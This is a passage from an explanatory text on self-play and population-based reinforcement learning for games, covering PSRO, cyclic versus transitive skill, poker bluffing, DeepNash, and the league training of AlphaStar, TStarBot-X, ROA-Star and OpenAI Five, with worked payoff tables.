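3. Use the table to calculate a mixture, which gives each policy in the population a probability. One option is the Nash equilibrium of the table.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents picked at random from this mixture. These opponents don't change during training, so the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem.
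5. Add the new policy to the population and go back to step 2.

In the war game, suppose that an early attack beats rapid expansion 90 percent of the time, expansion beats a defensive strategy 60 percent of the time, and defence beats attack 60 percent of the time. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average results are:

| | Against attack | Against expansion | Against defence |
|---|---|---|---|
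| Attack | 0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Expansion | −0.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Defence | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

If the population contains only expansion, the mixture is 100 percent expansion and the best response is attack. Once attack is added, it beats expansion, so the mixture becomes 100 percent attack and the best response is defence. Once defence is added, the equilibrium mixture is one sixth attack, one sixth expansion and two thirds defence. Every strategy scores zero against this mixture, so no new policy can improve on it and the procedure ends. Training only against the latest policy would have gone from defence back to expansion, then repeated the cycle.

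The second round also shows that an incomplete table can be misleading. When the table contains only attack and expansion, expansion looks worthless, even though the final mixture needs it. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that is only partly represented in the population. A table's equilibrium is therefore an equilibrium of the real game only if no policy outside the table can beat it, and reinforcement learning may fail to find a policy that beats it even when one exists.

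Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that use different mixtures of opponent policies. Putting all the weight on the latest finished policy gives the endless cycle, and weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play. In their experiments, Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy some minimum probability, because an agent trained only against an equilibrium mixture may never meet the situations that other opponents create.

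The computation required grows quickly, because each new policy needs its own training and, with K policies for each of n players, the table has Kⁿ entries. AlphaStar's league drew on both fictitious self-play and PSRO (Huang, Wu and colleagues, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, 2023), but its matchmaking rule used win rates instead of an equilibrium. Researchers continue to modify PSRO. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, language models write the policies as code.

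### Separating skill from cycles

Most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. An agent's rating is its average result against the whole population, and the difference between two agents' ratings is the transitive part of their match result. The rest of the result is cyclic, and for each agent it averages to zero over the population.

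In the war game, attack has an average result of (0 + 0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2. Expansion has −0.2 and defence has 0. The ratings predict +0.4 for attack against expansion, and the actual result is +0.8, which leaves +0.4. The other two matches also leave 0.4 in favour of the side that usually wins:

| Match | Actual result | Difference in ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack against expansion | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
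| Expansion against defence | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Defence against attack | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with smaller payoffs. Attack has the highest rating, but its equilibrium probability is only one in six. A developer who kept only the highest-rated agent would have one that loses to defence.

The split also depends on which strategies are in the population. If there were four copies of the defensive strategy instead of one, all three ratings would be zero, and the same game would look purely cyclic. An agent's rating therefore depends on the league as well as the agent.

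Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods on two strongly cyclic games. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas and wins the areas where they have more coins. Self-play did worst in both games when they judged it by only its final agent. When they judged it by all the agents it had produced, it slightly outperformed PSRO with equal or equilibrium weights in Blotto. It still did worst in the other game, but by less. Much of the benefit, at least in Blotto, therefore came from keeping a varied population rather than from the weights.

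The best method in Balduzzi and colleagues' comparison trained each agent in the equilibrium only against opponents it already beat or tied. They argue that training an agent against those that beat it would make the population less varied, since rock trained against paper becomes more like scissors. AlphaStar's developers mostly did the opposite, but they wanted each main agent to cope with all styles of play, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a population that covered many styles.

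### The spinning top

Self-play could hardly have succeeded at chess and Go if every level of skill contained long cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests why it did. In its model, a game's strategies are stacked by skill, and the width at each height shows how many strategies beat one another in circles. The stack is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow at the top, like a spinning top, because there are few ways to lose to everybody, many ways to play moderately well and few ways to play superbly.

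To measure the shape, the paper calculates the equilibrium of a payoff table and puts the strategies used in that equilibrium into a first cluster. It then removes them, calculates the equilibrium of the remaining strategies to get a second cluster, and so on. The order of the clusters represents skill, and the size of each cluster represents the extent of the cycles at that level. The paper applies this method to eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, with about 1,000 search programs per game, some of which were trying to lose. It also analyses 900 agents from AlphaStar's StarCraft II league. All nine games had roughly the predicted shape. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the largest clusters at middling ratings.

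A second experiment tested how many opponents an agent needs. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling among strategies. Above a critical population size, which varied by game, almost all runs reached the best strategies. By this account, an agent that begins by imitating humans starts above the widest part and needs fewer kinds of opponent. But there is no practical way to calculate the critical population size for a large game in advance.

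Full-sized Go provably contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof uses players that identify themselves to each other by where they place their first stones, then resign or play on according to a prearranged table. No one plays like this, so the proof doesn't establish whether a learning agent will run into such cycles.

The measured shapes also depend on which agents are sampled. In a very small game, a deep search can find perfect moves, so the strongest programs may play alike because the same search produced them. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with AlphaStar. Its early agents look as if they were trying to lose, because every later agent trained to beat them and they never trained to defend themselves. Blotto and Kuhn poker, a three-card game, do not fit the pattern at all. Their clusters grow towards the top, so strong play needs more mixing rather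 than less.

### How wins and losses can teach bluffing

Players in Kuhn poker need to mix their actions because they can't see each other's cards. Each player puts in one chip, making a pot of two. In a simplified hand, the first player has the highest or the lowest card with equal probability, and the second has the middle one. The first player can bet one more chip. The second player then either folds, which gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet. If the second player calls, or if there is no bet, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

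The second player risks one chip to win three, the two in the pot and the one just bet. If a share q of all bets are bluffs, calling gains on average

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

and folding gains nothing. The two are equally good when q is one quarter. A first player who always bets the high card reaches this figure by betting the low card one time in three. The table shows the first player's average gain from the pot and the bets if the second player has worked out the best answer:

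| Low cards bet | Bets that are bluffs | Second player's best answer | First player's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Always fold | 1.00 chips |
| 1 in 6 | 14% | Always fold | 1.17 chips |
| 1 in 3 | 25% | Either | 1.33 chips |
| 2 in 3 | 40% | Always call | 1.17 chips |
| All | 50% | Always call | 1.00 chips |

Never bluffing or always bluffing costs a third of a chip per hand. A player who never bluffs gets no calls when holding the high card.

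An agent can learn to bluff without any concept of deception. A bluff wins two chips if the opponent folds and loses one if the opponent calls. If the opponent calls with probability c, a bluff gains 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c chips on average, compared with zero for giving up. The policy gradient therefore makes bluffs more likely against an opponent that calls less than two thirds of the time and less likely against one that calls more.

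A poker agent that trains only against players who always call will learn never to bluff, and one that trains only against timid players will learn to bluff every time. Each policy is the best one against its training opponents but loses chips to an opponent who adapts. If both sides learn at once, frequent bluffing leads to more calling, which leads to less bluffing, then more folding, and then frequent bluffing again.

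### Regularisation

Fictitious play deals with such cycles by averaging over past policies. Regularisation instead changes the reward so that the current policies themselves converge. It penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy. The entropy bonus is a simple case in which the reference policy gives every action the same probability.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to train DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. In a game with one decision each, their modified reward is

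r − η × log(p(a) / p_ref(a)) + η × log(q(b) / q_ref(b))

where r is the original reward, p is the agent's policy and a its action, q is the opponent's policy and b its action, and η (eta) sets the strength of the pull. The first logarithm charges the agent for choosing an action that it now favours more than its reference policy did. The second pays it whatever the opponent is charged, so the game stays zero-sum.

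The pull toward the reference damps the policies' circling. Perolat and colleagues cite a proof that, in the exact version of the method, a measure of the policies' distance from a single resting point falls throughout learning, so the policies can't circle for ever. This resting point is a compromise between doing well in the game and staying close to the reference. It usually isn't an equilibrium, so the method makes it the new reference and starts again. The sequence of resting points converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

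They illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. The example sets η to 0.2 and starts from a reference that almost always shows heads. The first resting point below comes from the paper, and the next two come from solving the same equations again.

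| | Heads, player who wants a match | Heads, player who wants a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| First resting point | 90% | 26% |
| Second resting point | 47% | 39% |
| Third resting point | 48% | 50% |

DeepNash approximates the method with neural networks and a fixed number of learning steps per round, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. Calculating its exploitability would require finding the best response to it, which is infeasible in a game as large as Stratego, so the evidence that it came close to an equilibrium is indirect. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players without using search or data from human games.

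Ataraxos, a later Stratego program, keeps the reference for its moves fixed and gradually weakens the pull toward it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that the updates must shrink along with the pull to damp the cycles. When they weakened the pull too fast, the agent improved rapidly at first, but its choices lost their variety, it had little capacity left to learn, and it was often easy to exploit. When they weakened it too slowly, the agent remained underdeveloped.

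### Where the guarantees stop

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, but it may not do better. For example, playing each move a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors gains nothing on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. Lanctot and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Leduc poker, where neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable than PSRO, but PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents.

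With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees breaking even. Suppose that three players each show heads or tails, and that a player who differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. If everyone chooses at random, nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if everyone always shows heads. But a player who follows the first equilibrium and chooses at random, against two who follow the second and always show heads, is the odd one out half the time and loses one chip per game on average.

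The same thing can happen with two players whose interests partly coincide. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who has learned one is dangerous among drivers who have learned the other. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) adds cooperative components to the transitive and cyclic ones, which extends the decomposition to all two-player games. A single measure of competitive skill leaves these cooperative components out. Fictitious play still converges when all players have exactly the same rewards, but separate training runs may arrive at different conventions.

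Training methods can succeed without the guarantee. Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos to outperform earlier programs at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. Outperforming earlier programs doesn't mean that such an agent works well with partners it has never played with.

Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents depend on the partners they trained with. They used a game of laser tag in which an agent earns a point for tagging the other, who loses none. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random numbers, then paired agents from different runs. On the smallest map, the combined score fell from 30.4 with the original partners to 20.0 with new ones, a drop of 34 percent. On the largest map, it fell by 72 percent. When they trained the agents against mixtures of policies with a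 parallel version of PSRO, the drops were only 5.5 and 15 percent. In a game where the agents collected apples and didn't need to coordinate, changing partners made almost no difference.

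## Training runs in StarCraft: AlphaStar and later systems

AlphaStar combined imitation, the policy gradient and a league of varied opponents in one large training run. DeepMind's article *AlphaStar* (January 2019) describes a preliminary version that trained for 14 days and played only Protoss, one of the game's three races, on a single map. The final version trained for 44 days and also played the other two races, Terran and Zerg.

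### Imitating human players

AlphaStar's training began with 971,000 recordings of human games, all by players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500, the top 22 percent. Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate network for each race to predict the human player's next action at every step.

The developers also summarized the player's strategy in each recording. The summary listed the first 20 units and buildings in order, along with all the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. The network usually received this summary as an extra input, so the developers could later make it attempt a particular opening by supplying the matching summary. They left the summary blank in 10 percent of cases, so the network also learned to play without one.

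DeepMind then trained the network further to imitate 16,000 winning games by players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 6,200. In Protoss matches, this step raised the network's win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" program from 87 to 96 percent. The imitation agents averaged 3,699 MMR against people, higher than 84 percent of human players, before any reinforcement learning.

Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why they did not start from random play. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. Air units might be better, but an agent that builds a few and handles them clumsily will lose more often, so reinforcement learning makes it build fewer. It would discover their value only if, by luck, it built the right structures and then flew the units skilfully, over thousands of steps. Recordings of human games contain the whole sequence, so an agent that is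 first trained on them can already use air units.

### Rewards for winning and for following an opening

In the second stage, the agents played one another and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Two other signals kept their play close to human play. The agents received a penalty for action probabilities that differed from the imitation agent's, and some agents sometimes received an extra reward for following an opening sampled from the human recordings.

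The algorithm scored the agent's opening against a human's by edit distance, the number of items to add, remove or replace to turn one list into another. If the human built a Pylon, a Gateway, an Assimilator and a Cybernetics Core, and the agent skipped the Assimilator, the distance is 1. A second score compared the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole game. Each type of extra reward was active with 25 percent probability and had its own value function. Unlike the neutral rewards that Ng and colleagues described, these were meant to change the agent's behaviour, by making it practise openings it might otherwise have abandoned. During testing, the agent chose its own openings.

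A separate value function predicted the result of the game. During training, it received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's, which made its predictions less noisy. The policy never received the opponent's observations.

AlphaStar also used a new learning rule, the upgoing policy update, alongside a more standard one. The rule scores an action using what actually happened afterward, as long as each later action turned out at least as well as the value function expected. At the first action that turned out worse, the rule stops and uses the value function's prediction for the position just before that action, so a good move is not penalized for a later blunder.

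The table applies the rule to the four-move loss from the section on credit assignment, and to a win that starts from the same position:

| Move | Prediction in the lost game | Credit | Prediction in the won game | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 → 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.1 → 0.2 | +0.9 |
| Second | 0.2 → −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 → 0.5 | +0.8 |
| Third | −0.5 → −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.5 |
| Fourth | −0.6 → −1 (loss) | −0.4 | 0.6 → +1 (win) | +0.4 |

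The first move gets almost full credit for the win but no blame for the loss. If the algorithm had used the actual result in both games, the move would have scored −1.1 in the loss. The rule should help an agent keep a promising plan that it still carries out badly. The rule is also optimistic, because an action gets credit when the next few moves succeed by luck, but the calculation stops when they fail through bad luck.

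### Main agents and exploiters

The league contained 12 learning agents, each of which trained on 32 of Google's specialised chips, with 16,000 matches running at once. Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps per second, or some 190 billion over 44 days. The system occasionally saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new player in the league, and by the end there were almost 900 such players.

The agents had three different roles:

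| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 (one per race) | 3 (one per race) | 6 (two per race) |
| Aim | Beat everyone | Beat the main agents | Beat the whole league |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents and their past copies | All past players |
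| When the system saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset to the imitation agent | Never | After every copy | With 25% probability after a copy |

If there were no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to fill the 15 percent, the main agents played those games against one another.

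DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* article (October 2019) compares an exploiter to a friend who helps a player train by exposing that player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. For example, a main exploiter might find an odd early attack that only the current Protoss agent fails to stop. The system saves a copy of the exploiter, and the main agents keep playing against it until they can defend themselves. The exploiter then starts again from human-like play to look for another weakness. If a new exploiter has less than a 20 percent chance of beating the current main agents, it can train against their past copies, which gives it some wins to learn from.

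### Choosing an opponent by win rate

Equal shares for all past players, as in fictitious play, would waste many matches on opponents that the agent almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponent B with the probability

f(x_B) / (sum of f(x) over all candidates)

where x is the agent's chance of beating a candidate and f is a weighting function. The default is the "hard" weighting,

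f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates the matches on the most difficult opponents. Suppose an agent beats three past players 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by the total gives the shares in the third column:

| Agent's chance of winning | Equal shares | Hard weighting, p = 2 | Even-match weighting, x(1 − x) |
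|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows the rule for struggling agents, which the league also used for main exploiters.

The hard weighting differs most from equal shares when a rare strategy beats the agent. In a league of 100 past players, for example, the agent might beat 99 of them 95 percent of the time and the last one, an exploiter, only 20 percent of the time. With equal shares, the exploiter would appear in 1 percent of the matches. Learning to beat it 95 percent of the time would raise the agent's average win rate by less than one percentage point, so there would be little pressure to do so. Under the hard weighting, the exploiter would get 72 percent of the matches until the agent improved, which would push the agent to do well against the opponent it struggles with most.

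### How the tactics changed

The clearest description of changing tactics comes from the January league, in which every agent played Protoss. DeepMind gave the agents different aims: one agent might have to beat a particular rival, and another might have to beat a range of rivals while building more of a certain unit.

Early in training, the successful agents favoured quick, risky attacks. Some relied on Photon Cannons, fixed gun towers that a player can build near the enemy's base. Others used Dark Templars, invisible soldiers that can destroy an unprepared opponent. As training went on, agents discarded these rushes. Later agents built more workers than usual at a base to strengthen their economy, or sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

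Both changes fit the theory. A rush stops working once opponents learn to defend against it, and extra workers make sense only for a player who expects to survive the early attacks. But DeepMind's account describes which strategies replaced which and includes no experiment that isolates the reason. The agents had also begun by imitating people, so they did not have to invent cannon rushes or worker raids.

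DeepMind tracked the changes by calculating a Nash equilibrium of the league and counting the units its agents built. The mix of Protoss units, including Stalkers, Adepts and Disruptors, shifted throughout the 14 days. The equilibrium gave the most weight to the newest agents, which suggests they were beating the older strategies instead of returning to them.

Vinyals and colleagues found that one player in AlphaStar's final league entered the equilibrium on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely overtaken it. The exploiters moved quickly between combinations of units, while the main agents changed more gradually.

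The AlphaStar researchers searched the league for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beats the next at least 70 percent of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. The smaller number of main agents explains only a small part of this gap. Main agents made up a little under a third of the players, so roughly 2 to 3 percent of all possible groups of three contained only main agents. If cycles had been equally common in all groups, tens of thousands would have consisted entirely of main agents. Cycles involving exploiters were to be expected because exploiters were frequently reset.

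Professional players found AlphaStar's play both familiar and strange. The January version won two five-game series 5–0, against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, although MaNa later beat a prototype with a restricted camera view. TLO said that AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head", while its human style surprised MaNa. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer told DeepMind that league training had made the final version's play "unimaginably unusual". TLO praised that version's judgement of when to fight or withdraw, but MaNa could still spot weaknesses. These expert opinions are not independent, since all three players advised the project and TLO co-authored the scientific paper.

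### Results on the public ladder

DeepMind tested the final version on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which matches players of similar strength. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. It had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues report these ratings:

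| Race | MMR after 44 days |
|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 |
| Terran | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 5,835 |

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, and all three agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league. After 27 days of league training, the agents were already in the top 0.5 percent. League training raised their ratings well over 2,000 points above the imitation agents' average of 3,699.

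Each final rating came from only 30 games. In the rating model that Vinyals and colleagues used, a lead of d points gives a win probability of Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, the Protoss agent would beat a player with the Zerg agent's rating 78 percent of the time. The formula also implies a standard error of at least 130 points on each rating. The 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg is probably real, but the 227-point gap between Protoss and Terran could easily be due to chance. Even allowing for this error, the agents were far above the average player.

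A single league also cannot show whether a second run would arrive at the same tactics. The penalty for departing from human play applied throughout, so the 2,000-point gain did not come from wins and losses alone.

Recordings of AlphaStar's ladder games revealed some gaps in its strategy. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built the same four types of unit in all its matches against other Zerg players. In one game, a human hid a worker in an unseen part of the map. AlphaStar ignored it and lost to an attack by workers and Spine Crawlers, the Zerg defensive towers. Huang and colleagues observed that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and that Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush.

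The cannon rush complicates the claim that the league made AlphaStar robust. Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against 17 strategies kept out of the league, including a cannon rush, and the main agents improved against these opponents over time. But the opponents were also trained agents, and a person may carry out the same strategy differently, so improving against them did not guarantee a good defence against people.

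### TStarBot-X

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar with much less computing power. Their agent, TStarBot-X, played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. Its network had 20 million weights, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million, and its league processed data about 50 times more slowly. Part of that difference arose because AlphaStar had to learn three races and four maps.

The imitation stage needed a correction that the AlphaStar paper had not discussed, because a few routine actions are so frequent in human recordings that they crowd out rare but important ones. Han and colleagues gave the routine actions less weight and the rare ones more, which raised the agent's win rate against the Elite program from 68 to 85 percent.

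A league with AlphaStar's three roles then lost its variety. Within five days, its agents were building mainly five types of unit, and the others gradually disappeared. An earlier 20-day run had much the same result. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the exploiters. In AlphaStar's league, an exploiter could restart from the imitation agent and catch up with the main agent within a day or two. At Tencent's speed, the same amount of training would have taken more than ten days. Shorter training produced exploiters that could hardly compete, and the main agent pulled further ahead of them over time.

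To address this, they gave the exploiters a head start. They made six specialised versions of the imitation agent, each trained further on human games that featured a particular unit or plan, such as Mutalisks (fast flying units) or an immediate attack with workers. Some exploiters started from these versions, and others continued from earlier exploiters. One kind started from the past exploiter with the best record against the main agent. Another started from the one with the highest win rate against the main agent between 20 and 50 percent.

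TStarBot-X also used hand-written rules for a few critical decisions. Hydralisks counter Mutalisks well, but a player must first upgrade the main base, which happens perhaps once among thousands of actions. The agent might need a huge number of games to learn the value of that one action from wins and losses. The rules pushed the policy towards the upgrade when there were signs of Mutalisks, and reinforcement learning could then adjust the timing. TStarBot-X is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaStar of what agents can learn from results and recordings.

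The new league kept a much wider range of units. After 33 days, its main agent responded to Mutalisks with large numbers of Hydralisks, and built more Overseers to detect Lurkers, which attack from underground. In a two-day experiment, constantly rewarding the agent for copying human openings kept it close to those openings but significantly slowed its improvement.

TStarBot-X won every game against a player from the Diamond league and nine of ten against two players from the stronger Master league. These results are weaker evidence of skill than AlphaStar's ladder ratings because there were few games, TStarBot-X did not have to move a camera, and the two Master players were not Zerg specialists.

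Training also made the agent needlessly cautious. One strong exploiter walled off its base and then attacked with early Mutalisks. For a time, the main agent built Spore Crawlers, which shoot down air units, whenever it saw a wall, even if it had seen no sign of an air force. This made sense against that exploiter but wasted resources against opponents who built walls for other reasons. Han and colleagues regard the habit as overfitting to a correlation that held in the agent's league. Matchmaking that favors the hardest opponents can strengthen such habits.

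### Exploiters with a goal

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, trained a version of AlphaStar for ten days and found that its exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. Vinyals and colleagues had seen a similar decline among the main exploiters in their league and took it as a sign that the main agents were growing robust. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that a free search through all possible strategies becomes too difficult once the main agent is strong. An exploiter can fail to find a weakness that exists, and the ladder losses to cannon rushes suggest that some weaknesses remained.

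In ROA-Star, most exploiters have to follow a particular opening until their next reset. There are two kinds of these goal-conditioned exploiters. Exploitative exploiters start as copies of the current main agent and practise one of the openings with which it wins most often. They refine the details of a strong strategy and may discover errors in unit control. Explorative exploiters start from the imitation agent and practise openings that the main agent carries out least accurately, to find plans the main agent has neglected. At each reset, an exploiter has a 50 percent chance of becoming explorative, a 30 percent chance of becoming exploitative and a 20 percent chance of being free to choose its own strategy.

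The explorative exploiters revealed a flaw in AlphaStar's reward for following an opening. An agent could earn much of the reward by building the opening's common items and skipping the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded each correct item up to the first mistake, and added a training signal that pushed the policy towards the item it should have built. In tests on six unusual openings, when the new exploiters had built everything correctly up to the last item, they also built that item correctly 50 to 80 percent of the time. With AlphaStar's reward, the rate was zero for all six openings.

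ROA-Star also rewarded its agents for scouting. A second network, trained on human games, predicted the opponent's hidden units and buildings. Every 30 seconds, the agent received a reward if the network's error had fallen, which encouraged it to send units where they would see something informative. Agents trained this way discovered new enemy buildings much sooner. Against an opponent that relied on one type of Stalker attack, they won 52 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for agents trained without the network and reward. Against three other fixed strategies, the improvement was only 6 to 10 percentage points.

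After ten days of training with equal computing resources, Huang and colleagues played the main agents against all the players from both leagues:

| | AlphaStar, as rebuilt by Huang and colleagues | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Win rate against the most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |

The second row matters more for robustness because it shows that at least one player could beat the rebuilt AlphaStar almost every time. But the comparison may be unfair to the original AlphaStar, because each agent in the rebuilt league learned at less than a quarter of the original speed, and TStarBot-X had shown that AlphaStar's exploiters do much worse when they train too slowly.

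ROA-Star's main agent trained for 50 days and used about a quarter as many steps as an AlphaStar main agent. It won 32 of 60 games against three professional Protoss players, who played 20 games each. Its win rate fell as the professionals studied its games and tried new strategies.

### Small projects in 2026

By 2026, individuals and small teams were training agents for strategy games without a laboratory's budget. *Pluto*, for example, plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. Its developer describes it as a single neural network that learned all three races through self-play and controls the whole game without scripts. The developer doesn't mention using recordings of human games, but also gives no training details or match results, so it is hard to judge how strong the program is.

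*Pluto* also uses wins and losses after training has ended. It keeps a file of its results with each opening against each opponent, and chooses the next opening with a bandit algorithm, which favours options that have worked but still tries others in case they are better. If one opening keeps losing to a certain opponent, *Pluto* can switch to another in the next game without changing the network's weights. AlphaStar's ladder agents had no such record of their opponents.

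Generals.io, a simpler strategy game in which players capture territory and try to take the enemy's general, provides better evidence about starting without human games. In *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*, the developer explains that the first version of the agent imitated people because random play on a full-sized board almost never captures a general, which leaves hardly any wins to learn from. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka and Schmid, describes a later version that dropped imitation, reward shaping and the population of opponents, yet reached first place on a public ladder of more than 5,000 players with modest computing power. Human examples and a league are therefore not always necessary in games with hidden information, though StarCraft II has far more actions to explore.

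*Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) describes an agent for Warcraft III, another war game, from a project that a Reddit user called ToraxXx shared in October 2026. As the agent learned, the training system adjusted the income of the game's built-in computer player to keep the agent's win rate near 50 percent, where match results vary most. After training on one desktop computer, the agent eventually won nine out of ten matches against the built-in player's "insane" setting, which sees the whole map and collects twice the normal income.

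Voss calls the method self-play, but the built-in player is a program that doesn't learn. Changing its income makes the match harder or easier without giving it new strategies. The agent's 90 percent win rate against it could come from general principles of good play or from a few reliable ways to beat that program.

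## The training run in Dota 2: OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the system that played Dota 2, started from random play and trained against current and past versions of itself. Unlike AlphaStar, it did not begin by imitating people or train in a league that included opponents built to expose its weaknesses. Its developers used their knowledge of the game to write a long list of shaped rewards and some rules.

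### Ten months of self-play

Berner and colleagues date the run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. They sometimes had to restart it or go back to an earlier version, so the final agent had about 180 days of training. In that time it played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to OpenAI (2019). By the time it met the world champions, adjusting its weights had taken about 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. This made up only about 30 percent of the cost, and most of the rest went on running the games and calculating the agent's actions.

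Five copies of one network with 159 million weights played the five heroes. Each copy had its own memory of the match and an extra input that identified its hero. The copies received almost the same information, because teammates in Dota 2 share everything they see.

The game's publisher regularly changed the rules, and OpenAI's developers kept adding inputs and actions. They altered the network more than 20 times during the run, with methods they called surgery. When they added an input, for example, they set its weights to zero, so the network behaved exactly as before until training changed those weights. They moved the agent to a new version of the game only eight days before the championship match.

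In 80 percent of training games, the agent played against its current self. In the other 20 percent it played against a past version. OpenAI included these games to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns a narrow way to beat its latest opponent and forgets how to handle others. The system gave each past version i a quality score, qᵢ, and picked it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Whenever the current agent beat that version, the score changed by the rule

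new qᵢ = old qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions. If the past version won, its score stayed the same.

Dividing by pᵢ compensates for some versions playing rarely, so on average a version's score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the agent beats it. Suppose a pool of 100 versions includes one that the agent always beats and another that it beats half the time, and both start with the same score. Over 20,000 games against the pool, the first score falls by about 2 and the second by about 1. The system then picks the harder opponent about 2.7 times as often as the easier one.

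Every ten iterations, a copy of the current agent joined the pool with a score equal to the pool's highest. When the agent was improving quickly, nearly all the chosen opponents were recent versions. As progress slowed, they came from many more past versions.

Like AlphaStar's matchmaking, OpenAI Five's favoured difficult opponents, but its pool contained only past versions of itself, and no exploiter agents were trained to find its weaknesses. Much of the variety in its games came from randomising both teams' heroes and their starting gold, level, armour and speed, among other things. OpenAI had adopted randomisation after an earlier one-against-one program beat scripted opponents but struggled against people. That program began to beat people after its developers randomised the properties of the units, though other changes during development may have contributed.

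### Scripted decisions and 17 heroes

Hand-written rules controlled some of OpenAI Five's actions in a match: buying items, choosing which abilities to improve, deciding which items a hero kept ready for use, and steering the courier, a unit that delivers purchases. During training, the system randomly varied the lists of items to buy, partly by adding items that people often buy for the same hero. Berner and colleagues say this is the only place they used data from human games.

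The agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The developers also removed items that let a player control several units at once. We can therefore learn about movement, fighting, using abilities and sharing resources from OpenAI Five's results, but very little about choosing equipment.

Adding heroes was harder than early tests suggested. In small-scale experiments, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20 percent compared with training with 17 heroes. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the agent's play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the championship match. The company suggested several possible reasons, including poor matchmaking and a network that was too small, but had not investigated them.

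### The shaped reward

The agent earned or lost reward for about 20 kinds of event. These are the main ones:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying one of the outermost towers | +2.25 | Every hero on the team |
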